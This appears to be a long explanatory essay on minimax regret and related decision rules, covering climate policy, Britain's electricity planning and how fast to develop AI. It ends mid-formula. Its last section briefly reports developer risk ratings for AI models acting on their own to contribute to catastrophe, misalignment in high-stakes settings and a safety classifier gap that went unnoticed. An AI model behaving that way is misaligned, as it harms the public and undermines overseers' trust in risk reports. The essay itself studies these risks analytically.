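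The table gives the regrets for the two models at the ends of the range, because one of them is always the worst case. The averages in the last column are calculated from the paper's full table.

| Path planned for | Warming (°C per trillion tonnes) | Regret if GFDL is right | Regret if MIROC is right | Largest regret | Average over six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFDL (US) | 1.57 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.030 |
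| BCC (China) | 1.86 | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| FIO (China) | 1.94 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Hadley (Britain) | 2.29 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| IPSL (France) | 2.36 | 0.041 | under 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.012 |
| MIROC (Japan) | 2.44 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.015 |

The FIO path has the smallest maximum regret, so minimax regret selects it. Maxmin selects the MIROC path because total cost is highest under MIROC whatever the planner does, so she minimizes her worst-case cost by preparing for MIROC. If GFDL turns out to be right, the MIROC path would cost her about five times as much as the FIO path.

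The February 2021 draft of the paper reports the smallest maximum regret as 0.017, which is the largest loss from following some other path when FIO is right. By the paper's own definition, it should be 0.021, the largest loss from following the FIO path when some other model is right. Minimax regret selects the FIO path with either figure. The draft reports the same choice for all nine combinations of low, middle and high values of α and β, but it prints the full table only for the middle values.

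The comparison also covers only six paths, each ideal for one of the models. The paper notes that the true minimax-regret path might not be ideal for any of them, and interpolating between the published figures suggests that it isn't. A path planned for about 2.0°C per trillion tonnes, which matches none of the six models, would have a largest regret of roughly 0.014, about a third less than the FIO path. Like the health agency that splits a community between two treatments, the planner does best with a policy that is somewhat wrong in every state.

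All of this assumes that one of the six models is right. Researchers could in principle add more models, but no list can include a process that nobody has thought of. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) applies a different branch of decision theory to climate policy, one intended for cases where every model on the list may be wrong.

### When the discount rate is unknown too

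The 2021 paper took the discount rate as given, though economists have argued about it for decades. A standard formula from the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey breaks it into parts:

δ = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is how much less the planner cares about people's welfare because they live later, and η is how much less she values extra consumption for people who are already richer. Nicholas Stern, whose 2006 review called for fast and deep cuts, set ρ at 0.1 percent a year. William Nordhaus, who favored slower and smaller cuts, set it at 3 percent. For example, if η is 1 and growth is 2 percent, Stern's value gives a discount rate of 2.1 percent and Nordhaus's gives 5 percent. Then $100 of damage occurring a century from now counts as about $12 today at the lower rate and 67 cents at the higher one.

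*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) treats the discount rate as unknown. It allows every whole percentage from 1 to 7, which roughly covers the values economists have used. The seven rates and six climate models combine to give 42 states. The planner chooses among 43 policies, which are the best path for each state and a policy of no cuts.

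The minimax-regret choice is a path planned for a rate of 2 percent under all nine combinations of α and β. At the middle values of α and β, it is the 2 percent path for the French model, with a largest regret of 0.273. The planner incurs that regret by cutting emissions too little if the right rate is 1 percent and MIROC is the right model. If the right rate is 4 percent and GFDL is the right model, she has cut too much, and her regret is 0.270.

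The choice is near the bottom of the range because, in this model, cutting too little causes more regret than cutting too much. If MIROC is right and the planner knows it, her regret is 4.66 when she uses a rate of 7 percent but should have used 1, and 0.28 when she makes the opposite mistake. If she does nothing and the right rate is 1 percent, her regret is 44.2.

The resulting warming depends on the weights given to abatement cost and damage. The table shows peak warming if MIROC, the worst-case model, is right.

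| | Low damage | Middle damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap abatement | 1.25°C | 1.06°C | 0.88°C |
| Middle-cost abatement | 1.83°C | 1.56°C | 1.32°C |
| Expensive abatement | 2.66°C | 2.19°C | 1.86°C |

The discount rate stays at 2 percent across the nine cases, while peak warming varies by a factor of three. The weights strongly affect the outcome, but the authors only vary them by hand. They acknowledge that treating α and β as unknown as well would be better, but call this a formidable computational task.

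The temperatures are approximate. The paper's abstract measures warming from 1900–10, but the text measures it from the start of the simulated period. If the text is right, any earlier warming must be added. Warming peaks 118 to 149 years after the start of that period. In the paper's worked example, cumulative emissions then fall because the planner removes more carbon than the world emits. This requires carbon removal on a scale that the paper calls highly speculative. A planner who doubted it would work would want deeper cuts earlier.

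### A value judgment as a state

People will eventually observe future growth, but ρ and η are value judgments that research can't settle. It therefore isn't obvious what it would mean to regret having used the wrong ones.

DeCanio and colleagues give two answers. The first is that a planner who wants to act on the public's values may not know what they are, and people may not be clear about them either. The different discount rates are then ordinary states, because she could be wrong about which one reflects those values. The second answer covers the case where people know their values and disagree. DeCanio and colleagues admit that including the rates as states is then a bigger step, and that it might be more realistic to model climate policy as a political contest. They still like minimax regret in this case because it limits how far policy departs from any group's ideal, judged by that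 group's own discount rate. They suggest that people with incompatible values might accept it as a compromise.

I.e. the rule now compares losses across value systems, which raises a problem of measurement.

At a discount rate of 1 percent, a constant stream of output is worth 100 years of output today, and at 7 percent it is worth about 14. The same yearly loss therefore produces a much larger regret at a low rate, which gives low rates more influence. One alternative is to divide each regret by the value of all future output at the same discount rate. Applied to the paper's full table, this moves the minimax-regret choice from the French model's 2 percent path to its 3 percent path, which has smaller cuts. Neither measure is clearly right, so the finding in favor of 2 percent is less solid than its stability across the nine cases suggests.

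The limits of the range are debatable as well. Some economists defend a rate of zero, but the planning problem has no solution at that rate, so 1 percent stands in for it. A lower minimum would raise the largest regret of the 2 percent path and probably lead the rule to choose a lower rate. The rule also ignores how many people hold each view. If one economist in a thousand favored 1 percent, that rate would count as much as if half of them did. Someone who believes that discounting future people's welfare is wrong may also see no reason to compromise with those who do it.

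*A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* proposes an alternative to minimax regret for cases where models are uncertain and ethical views conflict, which is to look for policies that are good enough instead of the best.

### Between maxmin and expected utility

Economists applied minimax regret to climate policy well before Manski did. Manski and colleagues cite work going back to 1999, including a paper from that year by Richard Loulou and Amit Kanudia on strategies for cutting greenhouse gases and a 2014 paper by David Anthoff and Richard Tol on climate policy when extreme outcomes are relatively likely. In *Climate policies under climate model uncertainty*, Rezai and Van Der Ploeg (2017) compared the climate components of three integrated assessment models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, and found that the best policy depends heavily on which one the planner uses.

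In a set of slides on the same question, van der Ploeg (2017) included a "denier" model, in which human activity does not cause global warming. We can use the figures in the 2021 paper to estimate the effect of adding such a model as a seventh state. Every emissions cut is wasted if the denier model is right, so the minimax-regret choice among the existing paths moves from FIO to GFDL, the mildest of the six. The GFDL path has a regret of about 0.060 if the denier model is right and 0.066 if MIROC is right. Making no cuts would have a regret of 0.348 if MIROC is right, so even a planner who takes the denier model seriously makes substantial cuts.

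The next table compares the three rules. The entries in the expected-utility column are calculated from the two papers' tables, with every state given the same probability. *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment* (Drouet et al., 2015) also starts from equal weights for the climate models.

| States | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
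| Six climate models | MIROC | FIO | FIO |
| Six models and a denier model | MIROC | GFDL | FIO |
| Six models and seven discount rates | MIROC at 1% | IPSL at 2% | MIROC at 3% |

Maxmin always gives the deepest cuts, because the state with the most warming and the lowest discount rate is the worst for every path. Minimax regret falls between the other two rules only in the last row. In the first row it gives the same cuts as expected utility. In the second it gives smaller cuts than expected utility, because a single state in which all cuts are wasted affects the largest regret more than the average. The last column also depends on the probabilities used, and a planner who was almost certain of MIROC and a 1 percent discount rate would make nearly the same cuts as under maxmin.

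In the last row, the expected-utility path has an average regret of 0.121 and a largest regret of 0.783, compared with 0.136 and 0.273 for the minimax-regret path. With the minimax-regret path, the planner accepts a slightly higher average regret and reduces her largest regret by about two thirds. That looks like a good trade even to someone who finds equal probabilities reasonable, though the size of the benefit is subject to the same problem of comparing regrets across discount rates.

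Whether to list a mild state is currently disputed in the United States. In July 2025 the Department of Energy released a report by five scientists who accepted that the world is warming but thought that the damage might be smaller than commonly believed and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. Two months later the National Academies published a report that reached the opposite conclusion and cited no contrarian research. Manski calls this "dueling certitudes" and criticizes both reports for not using an explicit framework to weigh the costs of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

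### Why partial cuts make sense

Minimax regret gives useful intermediate answers for emissions partly because a planner can cut by any amount. In the model above, abatement costs rise with the square of the cut, so half the cut costs a quarter as much. Damage also rises with the square of warming, so the first cuts prevent the most harmful warming. Both features favor a moderate policy when the planner doesn't know which extreme is right.

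Both papers have the planner choose the whole emissions path at the start and keep to it, which overstates how much she has to settle in advance. If she starts with moderate cuts and warming turns out to be fast, she can cut more. Marangoni et al. (2021) study strategies that adjust emission cuts to observed warming, and measure how much more robust these are than strategies that don't adjust.

Finally, warming depends on total emissions over many decades, so no single year matters much. In the paper's scenario, emissions in 2000 were about 8 billion tonnes of carbon, which adds between 0.013 and 0.020°C of warming according to the six models. A planner who cuts too little for a year can largely make up for it by cutting more later, at a higher cost. This would no longer hold if warming past some level triggered an abrupt and irreversible change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The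 simple model has no such tipping points, and Manski warns that forecasts of them are especially unreliable because such events have no historical precedent.

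## Planning electricity supply, and the main objections to the rule

Great Britain's electricity system operator has used minimax regret to make decisions since at least 2015, under the name *least worst regret*. The operator, now called the National Energy System Operator (NESO), uses the rule to advise the government on how much generating capacity to buy, and has also used it to choose which parts of the transmission network to reinforce. Statisticians and economists have studied these decisions closely, and some think the operator should replace the rule.

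### How much capacity to buy

Each year the government holds auctions in which power stations and other suppliers offer to be available in a future year. Buying too little capacity risks power cuts, and buying too much wastes money. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe how the operator approached this in 2015, when it was planning for the winter of 2019–20. It drew up 19 scenarios. Five were core scenarios for how supply and demand might develop, and 14 were variations, such as a harsher winter or less renewable generation. For each scenario, it estimated the cost of securing x megawatts:

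cost = £17,000 × expected shortfall in megawatt-hours + £49,000 × x

The £17,000 is the value of a megawatt-hour that customers want but do not get, and the £49,000 is the price of one more megawatt of capacity. An extra megawatt provides one more megawatt-hour for every hour of shortage, so it is worth buying if planners expect more than 49,000/17,000, or about 2.9, hours of shortage a year. The official reliability standard is 3 hours.

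Each scenario has a best amount of capacity, and the regret of any other amount is its extra cost compared with the best. The table shows this for three invented scenarios in which the best amounts are 44, 47 and 50 gigawatts (GW). It uses the 2015 prices and assumes that each additional gigawatt cuts the expected shortfall by about 39 percent. Regrets are in millions of pounds.

| Capacity bought | Regret if 44 GW is best | Regret if 47 GW is best | Regret if 50 GW is best | Largest regret |
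|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 GW | 0 | 194 | 1,576 | 1,576 |
| 47 GW | 71 | 0 | 194 | 194 |
| 47.7 GW | 99 | 5 | 99 | 99 |
| 50 GW | 201 | 71 | 0 | 201 |

Least worst regret selects 47.7 GW, which is a little above the midpoint because the cost of buying too little rises faster than the cost of buying too much. Maxmin would select 50 GW, since the scenario with the highest demand costs the most whatever the planner does. In the real 2015 analysis, least worst regret selected 47.8 GW.

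NESO still uses the rule for capacity, but it now adjusts the result. An independent panel reviews its advice for the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), most recently in DESNZ's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). NESO recommended buying 5.0 GW one year ahead, for 2027–28, and 41.4 GW four years ahead, for 2030–31. The 5.0 GW includes a "risk premium" of 0.4 GW on top of the least-worst-regret figure. NESO first added a premium the year before, a step that the Panel of Technical Experts (2025) supported but called ad hoc.

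NESO needed the premium because it had moved some of the uncertainty from the scenarios into probabilistic simulations. With fewer scenarios, the rule produced a lower capacity figure than ministers were used to buying, so NESO added the difference manually. The officials evidently had a level of caution in mind that did not come from the rule. The panel wants NESO to explain how its method will become fully probabilistic and to set the premium by clear criteria. It also points out that a blackout would damage NESO's reputation, while NESO does not pay for excess capacity.

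### Which parts of the network to reinforce

For the transmission network, the options are combinations of projects. *CSNP*, a study for NESO by Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), works through an example with five possible reinforcements, A to E, which planners can combine in 32 ways. Planners estimate the cost of each combination in four scenarios, adding the cost of construction to the cost of running a network with limited capacity. The rule selects building all five, which has a largest regret of £1.5 million.

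In its methodology, NESO applies the test to urgent projects, which are those whose best delivery date is the earliest possible one in at least one scenario. Planners decide only whether to go ahead this year, and NESO says they review the decision annually.

When Palmer and colleagues raised the cost of building all five projects by £10 million in one scenario, an increase of 0.04 percent, least worst regret no longer selected project D. They recommend replacing the rule with *robust Bayesian analysis*, in which planners assign probabilities to the scenarios, calculate expected costs, and then vary the probabilities. A decision is robust if it "remains close to optimal" as the assumptions change, according to a related note for NESO.

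The £10 million test is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks. The increase implies a total cost of about £25 billion, and after it both combinations stay within about £10 million of the best one in every scenario, so choosing either would be a tiny mistake. The first choice under robust Bayesian analysis also changed, from all five projects to the four without D. Planners could see from that analysis how close the decision was, but they could have seen the same from a table of regrets.

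NESO gives more practical reasons for reconsidering the rule. It is moving to a single planned pathway for the next few years, and a rule that compares scenarios is of little use when there is only one. It also wants to build ahead of demand, and it considers least worst regret too cautious for that.

### When two scenarios decide everything

In the capacity table, the middle scenario has no effect on the choice. A planner could add a hundred more scenarios with best amounts between 44 and 50 GW, and the rule would still select 47.7 GW. Adding one scenario in which 51 GW is best would raise the choice to about 48.4 GW and cost roughly £36 million more.

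Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that if a decision consists of n numbers, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax-regret choice. The proof assumes that the planner can choose any intermediate value, that the minimax-regret choice is unique, and that regret under a scenario never falls as the choice moves further from the best one for that scenario. Capacity is a single number, so two scenarios are enough. In 2015 the two most extreme scenarios set the answer at 47.8 GW, and the other 17 could have changed considerably without affecting it. Similarly, the mildest and most severe of the six climate models determined how much to cut emissions. The result does not extend to choosing from a list of separate projects. Anderson and Zachary construct an example with three projects in which dropping any one of five scenarios changes the decision.

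The pace of AI development is also a single number. If regret behaves in the same way, the most hopeful and most frightening scenarios on the planner's list will determine the pace, and the scenarios in between will have no effect. Anderson and Zachary think the choice of extremes can be as arbitrary as a choice of probabilities. *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020), a report for Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, had also discussed concerns about least worst regret.

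Least worst regret depends on the extreme scenarios, but that does not necessarily make it too cautious. A planner who gave the three scenarios in the table equal probabilities and minimized average cost would buy 48.3 GW, more than under least worst regret, because the very high cost of a shortage would raise the average cost of buying less.

Anderson and Zachary propose that the planner divide the scenarios into core and extreme ones and assume only that each extreme is no more likely than its core scenario. She doesn't have to say how much less likely it is. She then looks for the choice with the smallest expected regret under the worst probabilities that satisfy this condition. If 47 GW is the core scenario in the table and the other two are extremes, the answer becomes about 48.1 GW, and it now depends on all three scenarios. NESO's network planners had already begun, in 2021–22, to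 use a version of the rule with weights on the scenarios to help a committee discuss marginal projects.

### An option nobody chooses can change the choice

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret can switch from one option to another when someone adds a third option that it does not select. He thought no reasonable rule should do this. Minimax regret therefore violates what economists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

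An invented example shows the problem. Pausing AI development yields 0 whether AI is safe or dangerous. Continuing yields 10 if AI is safe and −12 if it is dangerous. With only these two options, the largest regret is 10 for pausing and 12 for continuing, so minimax regret favors pausing. Now suppose there is a third option, accelerating, which yields 16 if AI is safe and −30 if it is dangerous. The best payoff if AI is safe is now 16, so the largest regret of pausing rises to 16. The largest regret is still 12 for continuing, and it is 30 for accelerating. Minimax regret now favors continuing, although the payoffs of pausing and continuing have not changed.

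Maxmin favors pausing in both cases, because the worst outcome is 0 from pausing, −12 from continuing and −30 from accelerating. An expected-utility planner who puts the probability of danger at p expects 0 from pausing, 10 − 22p from continuing and 16 − 46p from accelerating. She prefers continuing to pausing if p is below about 45 percent, whether or not she can accelerate. If she can accelerate, she does so when p is below 25 percent, but adding that option never moves her from pausing to continuing.

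Someone who wants a pause can exploit the same weakness. Suppose she adds a fourth option, shutting down existing AI systems as well, which yields −30 if AI is safe and 10 if it is dangerous. Pausing then has the lowest maximum regret again.

| Options on the list | Largest regret of pausing | Largest regret of continuing | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, continue | 10 | 12 | Pause |
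| Pause, continue, accelerate | 16 | 12 | Continue |
| Pause, continue, accelerate, shut down | 16 | 22 | Pause |

Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is the only best one in some scenario, someone can always make it the minimax-regret choice by inventing a suitable option to add to the list. They worry about this in network planning, where companies propose the projects that the planner will compare. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring regret against the median option in each scenario instead of the best one, which reduces the influence of a single extreme proposal. This does not help in the AI example, where the planner still pauses when there are two options and continues when there are three (taking the median of two options to be their midpoint).

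Allowing an intermediate pace makes the reversal smaller but does not remove it. If the planner can mix pausing and continuing, and welfare changes in proportion to the pace, she advances at 10/22, or 45 percent, of the continuing pace. Adding acceleration as an option raises this to 16/22, or 73 percent.

The rule's choice can also depend on whether decisions are considered together. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, building a project wastes 3 if it is unnecessary, and going without it costs 4 if it is needed. A planner who considers the project alone builds it. If she considers two identical projects together, building neither could cost 8, building both could cost 6, and building one could cost at most 4, so she builds one. This is the same hedging that made the health agency split its patients between two treatments, and a planner who approves projects one at a time loses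 it.

### What each rule gives up

Savage suggested using minimax regret for groups whose members assign different probabilities to the states, so that no member expects to lose very much from the group's choice. The reversal is easier to accept if the rule is used this way. Once acceleration is possible, a member who is certain that AI is safe expects to lose 16 from pausing instead of 10, and so has a stronger complaint against it.

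Manski replies that a planner has no reason to value consistency across different lists of options for its own sake, because she faces one list and needs to choose well from it. He adds that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option on the list dominates it, so the reversal never leads her to a plainly inferior option.

Manski's defense works best when the facts make clear which options are available. Acceleration should be on the list only if society could accelerate. In that case, a pause would forgo 16 in the safe state, and leaving acceleration off the list would hide that loss. With AI, people disagree about which options exist, including whether a worldwide pause is possible, so the people who draw up the list have a lot of influence over the answer.

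In 1951, John Milnor listed properties that seem reasonable for a rule that makes choices without probabilities, and proved that no rule has all of them. Three of the properties distinguish the rules discussed here, with expected utility represented by the version that gives every state the same probability.

| Property | Equal probabilities | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new option never changes how the old ones rank | Yes | Yes | No |
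| Adding the same amount to every option in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listing the same state twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |

The second property matters when a state brings losses that the decision cannot affect. Suppose an unrelated disaster in the safe state lowers the payoffs of pausing and continuing by 40 each, to −40 and −30. Their payoffs in the dangerous state are still 0 and −12. Maxmin now favors continuing, while minimax regret still favors pausing. Anderson and Zachary give a realistic case in which Britain may have to build an expensive hydrogen network for heating homes. Under maxmin, the cost of that network could determine how many power stations to build, even though the two are unrelated.

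Researchers later studied which conditions lead to minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary report that the economist Takashi Hayashi gave conditions in 2008 that only regret-based rules satisfy, and that Jörg Stoye gave eight conditions in 2011 that together imply minimax regret. Two of Stoye's conditions are weaker forms of independence. Under one of them, if each state has an existing option at least as good as the new one, adding the new option cannot change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. Acceleration changed the choice above only because it was the best option in the safe state.

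Restoring independence in full requires bringing probabilities back. Anderson and Zachary prove that any rule that compares options by their regrets, treats small changes smoothly and satisfies independence is equivalent to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities.

### Should the planner use probabilities anyway?

Savage also gave the main argument for doing so. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. Many economists conclude that uncertainty without probabilities does not exist. Someone who pauses in the two-option example acts as if the probability of danger were at least 45 percent. A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, would ask her to state that figure and defend it.

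Sometimes no probabilities for the scenarios can justify the minimax-regret choice. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options whose costs in three scenarios are 4, 3 and 3 for the first, 0, 5 and 2 for the second, and 5, 0 and 0 for the third. The cheapest option in each scenario costs 0, so these costs are also the regrets, and minimax regret selects the first option. Yet tossing a coin between the other two costs 2.5, 2.5 and 1 on average, which is less than the first option costs in every scenario. If the planner can mix the options, minimax regret selects a mixture and the problem disappears. This is another reason to include intermediate policies.

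Ignoring probabilities may raise costs only slightly in simple cases. Anderson and Zachary tested the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, where every cost was a random number between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maxmin and 0.329 under minimax regret. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely would have averaged 0.325, and one who chose at random would have averaged 0.5. But this test favors rules that ignore probabilities, because the scenarios were equally likely.

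The usual reply to the Bayesian is that when evidence is thin, the probabilities are arbitrary. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks how anyone could tell whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. He accepts that people's choices imply probabilities but denies that this makes them worth acting on. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars and strangers, but that would not show that the dogs never face real uncertainty.

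Giving each possibility the same probability does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how the planner divides them up. With two states, safe and dangerous, equal probabilities give continuing an expected welfare of −1, so the planner pauses. If she splits the safe state in two, according to whether AI is safe because it is easy to control or because progress stalls, the probability of danger falls to one third. The expected welfare of continuing then rises to about 2.7, so she continues, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

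This argument also counts against minimax regret, though less directly, because leaving a state off the list treats its probability as zero. Sunstein notices the same difficulty in the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's proposal to consider only "realistic" threats, since calling a threat unrealistic requires a judgment about its probability.

Robust Bayesian analysis avoids choosing one set of probabilities, but its results are easy to misread. In the network example, building all five projects was the best choice for 99.4 percent of the combinations of probabilities that Palmer and colleagues tried. They call this figure "confidence" in the decision, but that is justified only if every combination is equally credible. Similarly, with three options for AI, pausing is best for 55 percent of the possible values of p, which does not mean that pausing has a 55 percent chance of being right. The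 break-even points of 25 and 45 percent are more useful, because evidence might at least show whether p is above or below them.

### When regulators should prepare for the worst

Sunstein applies similar reasoning to regulation. If a rule would cost $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it whatever the probabilities. But this approach fails if a technology's harm could range from none to human extinction and its benefits from zero to trillions of dollars. Regulators might then turn to maxmin and try to eliminate the worst case.

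The philosopher John Rawls thought maxmin reasonable under three conditions: the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maxmin guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner used these conditions to defend precautions against climate change and genetically modified crops. Sunstein thinks the second condition rarely holds in policy disputes. He says eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

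Sunstein rejects the common objection that maxmin requires infinite risk aversion, because it assumes probabilities are available. He takes more seriously the objection that regulators rarely know so little about probabilities, since they can often say, for example, that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 percent. He also warns that a society that paid to eliminate every catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left to spend on serious hazards that are 90 percent likely.

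Sunstein advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much regulators would give up by avoiding it. Maxmin makes most sense when the worst case is much worse and avoiding it means giving up little. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Under maxmin, regulators would ban it to avoid the loss, which Sunstein considers a poor reason if $10 million doesn't matter much.

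Minimax regret makes this comparison without a separate test. The largest regret is $2 billion if regulators ban the technology and $10 million if they allow it, so under the rule they allow it. The rule reaches this answer because it treats a dollar of forgone benefit as equal to a dollar of avoidable loss. Regulators who consider some losses unacceptable would have to build that into their measure of welfare.

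AI does not neatly fit Sunstein's conditions for maxmin because both the possible harm and the possible gains are very large. He says that no simple rule is defensible in the hardest cases, which require judgment. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He is willing to accept that society may end up taking too many precautions.

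## Putting bounds on AI risk, and the pace they imply

Regulators who cannot assign a single probability to an AI catastrophe may still be able to give a range, as Sunstein thinks they often can for other dangers. Under minimax regret, a range is enough to set a pace for AI development if the planner can also say how good the benefits would be and how bad the catastrophe would be, though the size of the loss can matter more than the range.

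### What the planner would need to know

A planner deciding whether to pause needs four quantities: the probability p of catastrophe at full speed, the share of that risk that a slower pace would remove, the benefit B of continuing if all goes well, and the loss L if there is a catastrophe.

People usually estimate a probability by counting how often something happens in similar cases. Insurers know how likely a house is to burn down because there are millions of houses and some burn every year. There is only one history of AI, and it contains no catastrophe on the scale that advocates of a pause fear.

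The absence of catastrophes so far puts only a weak upper limit on the risk. Suppose developers have released 100 frontier models, each with the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance were 3 percent, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe in 100 releases, so a statistician could rule out anything higher with the usual 95 percent confidence. But a 3 percent chance per release would mean a 78 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 50 releases, and the true risk could be as low as zero. The limit also assumes that the next 50 models will be no more dangerous than the last 100, which is hard to believe if they are more capable.

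*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses this kind of reasoning in physics, where researchers wanted to know whether a new experiment could cause a disaster. Similar events occur in nature, and because none had caused a disaster, researchers could put an upper bound on the risk. The paper stresses that this bound was not an estimate, and that a very small bound is valid only if the theory behind it is very secure. Advanced AI has no natural equivalents to examine.

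Estimating how much of the risk a slower pace would remove is even harder, because it means comparing two histories, only one of which will happen. If the world pauses and nothing terrible follows, people will not know whether the pause prevented a catastrophe or there was never going to be one. Comparing countries that develop AI at different speeds would not reveal this, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would include people in the slower countries.

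Some benefits of existing AI systems are measurable, but B depends on systems that nobody has built. L is uncertain because it is partly a value judgment, like the discount rate in climate policy. The number of people who would die in an extinction is not in dispute, but people disagree about how to weigh those deaths against benefits such as a faster cure for malaria, and about whether to count the people who would otherwise have been born.

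### What developers' reports can bound

Developers have the best access to the most advanced systems, and Anthropic now publishes assessments of the risks from its own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026). The company kept its rating for automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence because its best tests had saturated.

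When a model passes every task in a test, the result gives a lower bound on the model's ability but no upper bound. The planner needs an upper bound to rule out the worst states.

These ratings are also hard to turn into a range for p because "low" could mean one in 50 or one in 5,000, and that difference can decide whether to pause. The ratings describe one company's present models, while p covers whatever the whole industry would build at full speed. The August report disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and others will follow. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) based its expectations of current models partly on experience with earlier ones, which is reasonable only while new models resemble old ones.

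A reader also has to trust the company. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August disclosures moderately encouraging "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Even an honest developer can miss things. Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material, and after disclosing the gap it revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological weapons.

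An incident proves that a certain kind of failure can happen, so the planner can drop any state in which it can't. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, mentions recent cyber incidents inside the company. But such incidents put no upper limit on the risk, and using a computer break-in to estimate the risk of human extinction requires many further assumptions.

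*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes that teams write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism, and in one exercise they had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. If the underwriters' figures were right, the chance that at least one of the imagined catastrophes happens would be a lower bound on the total risk, because it would leave out the unimagined ones.

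### What surveys can bound

Most published figures for p come from surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts defends the survey in its *FAQ*, noting that four wordings produced similar results, with medians of 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the fourth.

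That agreement shows that the answers do not depend much on wording, but they could still be wrong. A survey ten times as large would measure researchers' beliefs more precisely without showing whether those beliefs are correct. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports individual estimates ranging from almost zero, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

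*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 AI models from 33 developers about this risk, is an extreme case of more data adding little. According to the paper, the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, including published surveys of experts. Asking another thousand models trained on the same surveys would not help. Human experts read one another's estimates, so their answers are not fully independent either.

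Surveys also define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. With practical precautions, that number fell to five. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the list included unemployment and environmental harm, so a planner who takes p from this survey can't combine it with the loss from extinction.

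The evidence closest to what the planner needs comes from a panel that compares slow and rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the benefits. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

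| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The institute says that questions of this kind allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The identification is only partial because a world where progress is slow, with powerful systems harder to build than people expect, might be safer for reasons unrelated to its speed. In that case, a government that slowed AI down deliberately would not get the same reduction in risk. The slow scenario also isn't a pause, because AI in it still becomes a capable assistant to human workers.

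### From a range to a pace

Suppose that the planner can bound p but knows nothing else about it, so that it could be anywhere from p1 to p2. Pausing yields 0. Full speed yields B if AI is safe and −L if there is a catastrophe. At pace x, welfare is the share x of what full speed would yield on average:

w(x, p) = x[(1 − p)B − pL]

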